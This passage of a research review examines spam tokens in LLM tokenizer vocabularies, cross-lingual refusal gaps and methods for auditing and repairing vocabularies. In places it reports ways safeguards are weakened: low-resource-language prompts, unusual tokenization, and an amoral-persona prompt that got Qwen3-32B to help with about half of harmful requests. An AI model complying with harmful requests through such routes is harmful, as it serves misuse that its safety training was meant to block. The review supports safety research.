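The gap was also about the same size on neutral and safety-critical topics. For Qwen2.5 7B, the difference between the first and last columns was 18.2 points on neutral topics and 19.8 on safety-critical ones. This looks more like a general weakness in handling these languages than a specific failure to recognize harm.

The way the study scores replies is a further problem. It gives each reply y to a prompt x the score

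S(x, y) = (1/N) Σ log P(t_i | x, t_1, …, t_{i−1})

where N is the number of tokens in the reply and P is the probability of each token given the text before it. The reply with the higher score wins. Suppose the log-probabilities add up to −10 for the agreeing reply and −12 for the refusal. If the replies have 20 and 30 tokens, their scores are −0.50 and −0.40, and the refusal wins. If a different tokenizer cuts the same replies into 60 and 66 tokens and the totals stay the same, the scores become −0.17 and −0.18, and the agreeing reply wins. Token counts can therefore affect the measured preference even when the model finds each complete reply exactly as likely as before.

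*IndicSafe* also tried to rule out the tokenizer as a cause by running 5,000 of its prompts in 12 languages through two tokenizers. It found no text that they couldn't represent and concluded that poor coverage of the scripts did not cause the safety differences. However, the tokenizers came from two older language models, IndicBERT and XLM-R, rather than from the chatbots it tested. Tokenizers that start from bytes can represent any text, so passing this check doesn't show how finely they split it.

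### Separating token count from data

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, used statistics to separate the two causes. For each of 31 languages, they took Qwen3-32B's average activations when it answered normally and subtracted its average activations when it played a character. The resulting direction represents the model's usual role as an assistant in that language. They measured how closely each direction matched the English one.

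The match was worse in languages with more tokens per character (rank correlation −0.875) and better in languages with a larger share of web pages (0.774). These two properties are correlated, so Yoo and colleagues used a regression to estimate the effect of each while holding the other fixed. Web share had a coefficient of 0.485 and token count −0.429, so each seemed to contribute about equally. The length of the direction, which reflects how far apart the two states are, depended clearly on web share (0.758) but not on token count. With only 30 languages to compare with English, the regression can't separate the two effects precisely, and web share only roughly approximates a language's share of the training text, which Alibaba hasn't published. The regression also covers the model's internal state, not its refusals.

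Training models that differ only in their tokenizers can separate the causes more cleanly. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) did this with 14 existing tokenizers, including GPT-4o's. Each model had about a billion non-embedding parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens from the same collection, 40 percent in English and 15 percent each in Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. Tokens shared by several vocabularies started with the same embeddings.

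The models then answered simple multiple-choice questions, such as what the capital of France is, both in clean form and with changes such as typing errors or missing accents. Altıntaş and colleagues report the relative drop in accuracy, so a fall from 80 to 60 percent is a drop of 0.25. "Noise" in the table means errors such as typos and misplaced spaces.

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary size | Drop from noise, English | Drop from noise, other languages | Average drop, all changes |
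|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 32,000 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| ByT5 | 259 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | about 200,000 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 | about 128,000 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Gemma 2 | about 256,000 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

ByT5 splits text into single bytes and so needs the most tokens, but the model using it was slightly more robust than the one with GPT-4o's vocabulary. The model using TokenMonster, whose vocabulary comes only from English text, was the most robust, though it was less accurate on clean questions. Altıntaş and colleagues conclude that token counts don't explain the differences in robustness.

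The model with GPT-4o's polluted vocabulary did about as well as the average of all 14. Its Chinese training text came from a collection of high-quality pages, which probably contained few of the spam phrases and left many of those tokens under-trained. The questions didn't contain such phrases either, so the result suggests that unused spam tokens do little harm to ordinary answers.

TokSuite did not measure safety. Its models had no post-training, so they had never learned to refuse anything. Researchers could extend the comparison to refusals by giving all 14 models the same safety training and then the same harmful requests in all five languages. They have some reason to expect tokenization to matter, since Altıntaş and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that splitting a text into tokens in unusual ways can weaken a model's safeguards while preserving the text's meaning.

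### Recognizing harm without refusing

If splitting text into many tokens hid the meaning of a harmful request, the model's internal state should be much the same for harmful and harmless requests. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested this in Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. On average, the models refused 87.9 percent of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages but 43.9 percent in six low-resource ones: Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba.

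Aziz and colleagues used the high-resource languages to find an internal direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They then scored requests in the other languages by their position along it. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had a better than 85 percent chance of scoring above a randomly chosen harmless one. The models' internal states therefore usually distinguished the two kinds of request, but harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower and often fell short of the range where the models refuse.

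Adding the direction to the model's internal state restored many refusals. Aziz and colleagues built a method that adds it when a request seems harmful and removes it otherwise, and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language. The average difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from 34 points to 54.5 with the same tokenizer. Splitting text into many tokens could still be one reason for the low scores, because the study didn't compare them with token counts. But the results show that developers can repair part of the gap without changing the vocabulary.

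In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) report a less hopeful result from four models and four African languages. In most cases, harmful requests in these languages produced less than 10 percent of the internal refusal signal that English requests did. The researchers name the splitting of words into many tokens as a possible cause, especially in Amharic, where the models repeated prompts and wrote corrupted characters. But they also describe a fluent Swahili reply in which Mistral complied with a harmful request it had plainly understood.

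Their refusal figures don't closely follow how severely the tokenizers split each language either. The average probability of a standard refusal phrase was similar in Amharic (0.18 percent), Swahili (0.22 percent) and Twi (0.23 percent), although the tokenizers split Amharic most severely. In Hausa it was 3.57 percent. This measure misses refusals that are phrased differently or written in another language, so it is weak evidence of the true refusal rates.

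### Chinese and languages with scarce data

If polluted tokens caused the safety gap, a model with GPT-4o's vocabulary should refuse harmful requests less reliably in Chinese than in a language with scarce data but no known spam tokens, such as Swahili. None of these studies makes that comparison with GPT-4o's vocabulary. Qwen's vocabulary has 48 polluted Chinese tokens, yet the order is reversed. Aziz and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 7B refused 85.6 percent of harmful requests in the high-resource group, which includes Chinese, and 28.8 percent in the low-resource group.

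Yoo and colleagues told Qwen3-32B, which has the same vocabulary, to play an amoral character and then gave it 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. The model gave clear, useful help with 51.1 percent of them on average, but never in Chinese.

But Qwen is a weak test of the idea. It has far fewer polluted tokens than GPT-4o, and its Chinese developer, Alibaba, probably did much more safety training in Chinese than in Swahili. Yoo and colleagues suggest that training Qwen to avoid politically sensitive topics in Chinese may also have changed how it behaves in that language.

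Even a good result for Chinese on GPT-4o would not rule out harm from polluted tokens. Suppose the tokens raise the harmful-answer rate by 2 percentage points, while plentiful Chinese data lowers it by 20 compared with Swahili. Chinese would then look 18 points safer than Swahili, and the comparison would hide the tokens' effect. Using GPT-4 Turbo as a control, as in the comprehension tests, would not fully solve this, because the two models differ in training as well as in tokenizer.

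Neglect of a language could explain both problems. A developer with few Chinese-speaking staff, for example, might miss the spam in its Chinese text and also write too few Chinese examples for safety training. But a polluted vocabulary doesn't always indicate neglect. HyperCLOVA X has Korean spam tokens even though Naver, a Korean company, had good reason to train and test the model in Korean. Models also refuse harmful requests less reliably in Amharic and Swahili, where no one has reported spam tokens, which suggests that the safety problem can arise without a polluted vocabulary.

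Researchers could separate these explanations by training two models on the same text, one with o200k_base and the other with a version that replaces the 773 polluted tokens with the next most frequent pairs. If both models then received identical safety training, any consistent difference in their refusals of Chinese prompts would have to come from the vocabulary.

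## Auditing and repairing a vocabulary

An auditor can find the spam tokens in a vocabulary from the token list alone, but needs the model to find out whether they cause trouble, because two models with the same vocabulary may have learned different tokens. The table sets out an audit in six steps. Researchers have published results for the first four. For spam tokens, the last two are still only proposals.

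| Step | Access needed | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List the longest tokens in each script | Token list | Short tokens, and most spam written with spaces | Minutes |
| 2. Label them | Token list, native speakers, search engine | Spam that the labellers don't recognize | Hours or days of work |
| 3. Measure the embeddings | Model weights | Spam that the model has learned well | Minutes |
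| 4. Ask the model to repeat and explain the tokens | Permission to send prompts | Tokens that fail only in other tasks | Minutes for a short list, days for a whole vocabulary |
| 5. Compare refusals with and without the tokens | Control over how text becomes tokens | Kinds of harm that the test requests don't cover | Thousands of answers to judge |
| 6. Search the deployed model's output | The operator's logs | Phrases missing from the list | Continuous but cheap |

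### Carrying out the steps

The auditor sorts tokens by length within each script because long runs of spaces and punctuation from program code would otherwise fill the top of the list. A two-character token like 毛片 ("pornographic film") would still rank too low to be noticed, so the auditor should also label a sample of the short tokens.

Labelling can be cheap. Zhang and colleagues paid twelve labellers six dollars an hour to label the long Chinese tokens in o200k_base, which took the team more than six hours. Six hours of work from all twelve would cost $432. A classifier saves work on larger vocabularies, but theirs needs search results for every token and has no reported error rate. Native speakers should therefore check a random sample of the tokens a classifier passes as normal, as well as those it flags.

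Before examining the weights, the auditor can set aside unreachable tokens, which the tokenizer never produces. Land and Bartolo, who worked at the AI company Cohere, found more than 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens that had been added by hand to the vocabulary of the company's Command R models.

The embedding measures then rank the remaining tokens by how under-trained they look. The auditor should check both the input and output embeddings, because the gambling tokens in gpt-oss look well trained in one and almost untrained in the other.

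Testing a whole vocabulary by prompting is slow. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, needed about 10 hours for Llama 2 7B Chat and 60 hours for Gemma 2B on a machine with two A100 graphics processors. Their faster method tests a tenth of the tokens, trains a classifier on the model's internal values during those tests, and retests only the tokens the classifier flags. This took an hour and a half on average but found only 64 percent of the glitch tokens. An auditor who already has a list of suspect tokens can prompt the model with every token on it, since 1,000 tokens take about 14 minutes even at Gemma's speed.

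The number of glitch tokens an audit finds depends on the exact prompt. Zhang, Bai and colleagues counted 6,425 in Llama 2 7B Chat by asking it to repeat each token. In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) counted 4,743 in the same model with a similar request that also supplied the first words of the answer. They had excluded 229 untestable tokens, too few to explain the difference.

For the refusal test, each harmful request needs three versions: one with the suspect token, one with the same phrase split into familiar tokens, and one without the phrase. Comparing the first two isolates the token's effect, and comparing the last two shows the effect of the words themselves. If a token raised the harmful-answer rate from 2 to 4 percent, the auditor would need about 1,140 requests per version for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level. The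 test also requires sending token numbers to the model instead of text, which is easy with open weights, but most chat services accept only text.

Only the operator of a service can do the last step properly, because it could search its logs for the listed phrases and count hits per million replies, leaving out conversations in which the user had brought up gambling. Outsiders have only scattered complaints as evidence, as in 2026.

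### From 1,000 tokens to a short list

Suppose an auditor starts with the 1,000 longest Chinese tokens in a vocabulary, and 100 of them are spam.

| Stage | Assumed rates | Spam left | Ordinary left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% are spam | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Classifier | Flags 80% of spam and 5% of ordinary tokens | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Native speakers | Keep 95% of the spam and 20% of the ordinary tokens | 76 | 9 | 85 |
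| Repeat test | Model fails on 50% of the spam and 11% of the ordinary tokens | 38 | 1 | 39 |

The native speakers have to read only 125 tokens instead of 1,000, but the classifier misses 20 spam tokens, which are among the 875 it labeled normal. A random sample of 100 of those 875 would contain about two spam tokens, enough to show the auditor that the classifier misses some spam.

The 39 tokens that fail the repeat test are candidates for repair. The list of 85 is better for monitoring the model's output, because a model that can repeat an advertisement perfectly may have seen it often in training and may be more likely to write it unprompted.

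### Cleaning the text before training

The easiest repair is to keep spam tokens from forming. Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokenizer from text that represents the model's training text, and processing both in the same way. Otherwise, malformed tokens can enter the vocabulary. Yi, a Chinese-English model, has the tokens "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly", probably because a program mishandled the code for a line break, "\n", and left its "n" attached to the next word. Training a small model first and checking it for under-trained tokens would catch many such mistakes before the full training run.

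Training the tokenizer and the model on the same text doesn't remove spam, so the developer has to clean the text first and then take both the tokenizer's sample and the model's training text from the cleaned version.

Land and Bartolo also suggest future research on limiting how much one document can add to a pair's count. With a limit of one, the Chinese news page that repeats a gambling phrase 67 times would count once. The limit would not lower the counts from the 900 hijacked pages in the toy corpus, because each contains the advertisement only once. Removing duplicate lines before counting would reduce those 900 copies to one.

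### Removing leftover fragments

Ordinary BPE keeps every intermediate token. Chizhov, Arnett and colleagues (2024), in *BPE Gets Picky*, introduced a version called Picky BPE that can drop them while it builds the vocabulary. Whenever it merges tokens x₁ and x₂, it calculates for each one how often it occurs in that pair. For x₁ the measure is

IoS(x₁) = (occurrences of the pair x₁x₂) / (all occurrences of x₁)

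If the result reaches a chosen threshold, such as 0.9, the algorithm deletes x₁. For example, the fragment "entucky" nearly always follows a K, so the algorithm deletes it after adding "Kentucky" as a token. If a deleted token's parts later become the most frequent pair, the algorithm can restore the token.

Chizhov and colleagues tested Picky BPE on small translation models for English, German, Estonian and Ukrainian. The translations were about as good as with ordinary BPE, or slightly better, and the text needed no more tokens. Most of the tokens that Picky BPE deleted had looked likely to be under-trained. The researchers lacked the computing power to test large language models.

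Deleting fragments does not delete spam, however. In the toy corpus, the last merge joins 天天中 and 彩票 ("lottery") into an advertisement. The fragment 天天中 occurs 900 times, always in this pair, so it scores 1 and the algorithm deletes it. But 彩票 occurs in the pair 900 times out of 940 and scores 0.96, so the algorithm deletes this everyday word too, while keeping the advertisement. The word could return later if its 40 other occurrences were enough to add it to the vocabulary. Cleaning the text before building the vocabulary avoids the problem.

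*LiteToken* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes fragments from the vocabulary of a finished model. It looks for tokens that rarely occur on their own and have predictable neighbours, such as " includ". In o200k_base, it flagged 10,337 of the tokens written in basic Latin characters, or 8 percent.

When a flagged token appears in the input, LiteToken undoes the merges that made it and rejoins the pieces without using flagged tokens. For example, " cor" + "ruptions" becomes " corruption" + "s". LiteToken also deletes the flagged tokens' unembeddings, so the model can't output them.

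Qwen3 8B's score on a reading test fell only from 0.833 to 0.829 after the change, without any retraining. Misspelled questions often contain odd fragments, and misspellings lowered the model's score by 0.82 points after the change, compared with 1.78 points before it. Sun and colleagues left Chinese tokens alone, although they noticed fragments there too, such as the first three characters of the idiom 莫名其妙 ("baffling").

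### Repairing the model's response

GlitchProber leaves the vocabulary unchanged and adjusts the model's internal values. It uses a sample of normal tokens to find neurons (single values inside the network) that are almost always active and others that never are. When a glitch token appears in a prompt, it adds a fixed amount to the values of neurons that should be active and divides the values of those that should be inactive. In Llama 2 7B Chat, it does this in layers 19 to 28 of 32 because the effects of glitch tokens grow in the later layers.

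GlitchCleaner trains a small correction instead. A layer of the model contains large tables of weights, and for some of these tables, W, the method calculates

W′ = W + λAB

The factor λ is 1 if the prompt contains a token from a list of known glitch tokens and 0 otherwise. A and B are narrow tables that the developer trains while the rest of the model stays fixed. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, or 16.8 million in total, A and B together have only 32,768. The whole correction adds less than 0.1 percent to the model's size.

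Fan and colleagues compared the two methods with ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the model's own weights. The table averages their results over five small models from Meta, Google, Mistral, Alibaba and 01.AI, except for speed, which they measured only on Llama 2 7B Chat. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Version | Glitch tokens repaired | GSM8K | MMLU | Tokens per second |
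|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 31.4 | 50.8 | 66.3 |
| GlitchProber | 50.1% | 25.0 | 48.9 | 11.8 |
| GlitchCleaner | 86.9% | 31.0 | 51.1 | 62.8 |
| Fine-tuning | not given | 25.5 | 49.0 | not given |

GlitchProber's average loss in mathematics comes almost entirely from one model, Yi 6B, whose score fell from 40.7 to 11.2. The other four lost less than a point on average. The speed figure comes from a simple version of GlitchProber that Fan and colleagues wrote, so a better implementation might be faster.

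GlitchCleaner's repair rate probably overstates how much it helps. A token counts as repaired if the model can copy it, and Fan and colleagues trained the correction on the same tokens and copying prompt they used to test it. They also trained it for spelling and counting letters, with success rates above 92 percent on Llama 2. None of these tasks tests whether a model can interpret a gambling phrase or will refuse a harmful request containing one. It would be fairer to train the correction on half the tokens and then question the model about the other half in new sentences.

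Fine-tuning carries the most risk because its changes affect every prompt. Zhang, Bai and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 3,000 copying exercises, and its MMLU score fell from 45.3 to 22.9 percent, below the 25 percent that guessing would give. In the GlitchCleaner study, the same model lost only about four points, so the damage evidently depends on how the developer trains the model. Training on ordinary text with the difficult tokens mixed in should be safer than training on thousands of nearly identical exercises, though neither study tested it.

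### Blocking the tokens or cutting them up

Software can stop a model from writing a token by setting the token's score low enough to make its probability zero. The other probabilities then grow in proportion. Suppose that at the end of a message the model gives a lottery advertisement a probability of 60 percent, the correct end marker 10 percent, and another piece of stray text 30 percent. If the software blocks the advertisement, the marker rises to 25 percent and the stray text to 75 percent, so the message still usually ends wrongly. In the tool calls that failed in 2026, blocking would have hidden the most visible symptom and probably left many of the calls broken.

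Blocking a token doesn't stop the model from writing the same phrase with shorter tokens, such as 天天, 中 and 彩票 for 天天中彩票. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (2025) describes an exact way to run a model with any subset of its vocabulary. The method preserves the probability of each text, so the model would be just as likely to produce the advertisements.

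Splitting spam tokens into smaller ones at the input looks more promising. LiteToken's procedure could undo the merges behind listed spam tokens, as it does for fragments. The advertisement would then reach the model as "every day", "win" and "lottery", three words it has learned. Nobody has tested LiteToken this way, but in experiments by Yang and colleagues and by Tang and colleagues, splitting or replacing problem tokens improved answers and reduced unsafe output. Customers of a closed model should be able to get a similar effect by putting spaces between the words.

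### Why replacing a vocabulary is expensive

During training, all of a model's other weights adapt to its embeddings and unembeddings. A new vocabulary adds tokens that have neither. It also changes how text is split, so even words the model knows can become unfamiliar sequences of tokens. Retraining from scratch would solve this, but even a model of modest size, LFM2-8B-A1B, was originally pretrained on 12 trillion tokens.

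Newer methods choose better starting weights for the new tokens. *TokAlign* (Li, Zhang and Zong, 2025) runs the same text through the old and new tokenizers and records which tokens tend to occur near each other. Each new token then starts with the weights of the old token that occurs in the most similar contexts. The developer first trains only the embeddings and unembeddings, and then the whole model.

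They used this method to give Pythia 1B, a mainly English model, the vocabulary of Alibaba's Qwen2. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. It averaged 8.2 across 13 languages with the old vocabulary and about 120 right after the switch. The best earlier method gave about 340. Further training on text in those languages reduced the 120 to 6.9. With the new vocabulary, Chinese text needed half as many tokens. In general, about 5,000 training steps restored a model's original performance.

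Other methods involve different compromises:

- *TokAlign++* (2026), a successor to TokAlign, recovers 96.46 percent of the original performance on average when applied to more models. It works better when the old and new vocabularies overlap more.
- *Training-Free Tokenizer Transplantation via Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* (2025) needs no retraining. It builds each new embedding as a mixture of a few existing ones.
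- *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) continues the old tokenizer's merges on new text, followed by a small fraction of the original pretraining. Models write up to 9 percent more slowly in languages that the old vocabulary already handled well. Because the old merges stay, the old spam tokens would stay too.

*Cross-Tokenizer LLM Distillation through a Byte-Level Interface* (2026) describes moving Llama 3.2 3B to Qwen2's vocabulary by training the changed model to imitate the original. The new version nearly matched the old one on several knowledge tests but followed instructions less well. Post-training teaches both instruction following and refusal, so refusals might suffer too. A developer who replaces a vocabulary should repeat the safety tests in every language.

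Replacing 200,000 tokens to get rid of 773 would rarely be worth the trouble. A developer can instead replace individual tokens. *Learning Faster with Better Tokens* (2026) did this to make models better at summarizing specialized text, and found 1,528 replaceable tokens in Llama 3.1 8B and 3,987 in Qwen2.5 7B. A token qualified only if it was under-trained and the tokenizer never produced it. Spam tokens don't meet the second condition, because the tokenizer produces them when someone types the advertisement. To replace them, a developer would have to add a rule that splits those phrases into other tokens.

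### Legitimate uses of spam phrases

Filtering spam phrases out of prompts would prevent content moderators from asking a model whether a post advertises illegal gambling, and researchers from using one to sort thousands of such posts. It would also affect people with no interest in gambling. For example, 菲律宾申博 is the name of a betting site, but 申博 is also short for applying to a doctoral programme. Zhang and colleagues report that mainstream Chinese internet services redirect searches for the phrase to PhD applications in the Philippines. A filter built from their lists would also catch ordinary terms such as "sports lottery".

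This objection applies strongly to filters that delete or reject text. It applies much less to removing a token, because the phrase stays in the text and the model reads it in smaller pieces. The moderator would probably get better answers than before. Blocking tokens only at the output would do an intermediate amount of harm, because the model could no longer quote an advertisement with the usual tokens but could still spell it out with others.

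Cleaning the training text is a harder choice, because a model that has never seen a gambling advertisement may not recognize one. Developers could remove repeated copies before building the vocabulary, so that no advertising phrase becomes a single token, and keep a few examples in the model's training text, preferably with explanations of what they are. This departs slightly from the advice to use identical text for the tokenizer and the model, but it is harmless here because the tokenizer would split the phrases into ordinary words that the model sees often.

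### Who has to disclose what

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's July 2025 template for these summaries covers the main data collections and the web domains that supplied the most text. Such a summary would reveal little about spam in a vocabulary, because spammers spread their phrases over many unrelated sites, few of which would be among the largest sources. The summary also covers the text used to train the model, which may differ from the text used to build the tokenizer.

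A published token list lets anyone carry out the first two steps of the audit, as outsiders did with OpenAI's list in 2024.

Some developers have gone further voluntarily. Land and Bartolo published their detection program and detailed reports on many models, including Cohere's own, and Google's Gemma team corrected a tokenizer error that the two had reported. Such voluntary work does not seem to be common. According to *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026), developers who build on an existing model usually keep its tokenizer by default and rarely test or document whether it suits the new language or subject.
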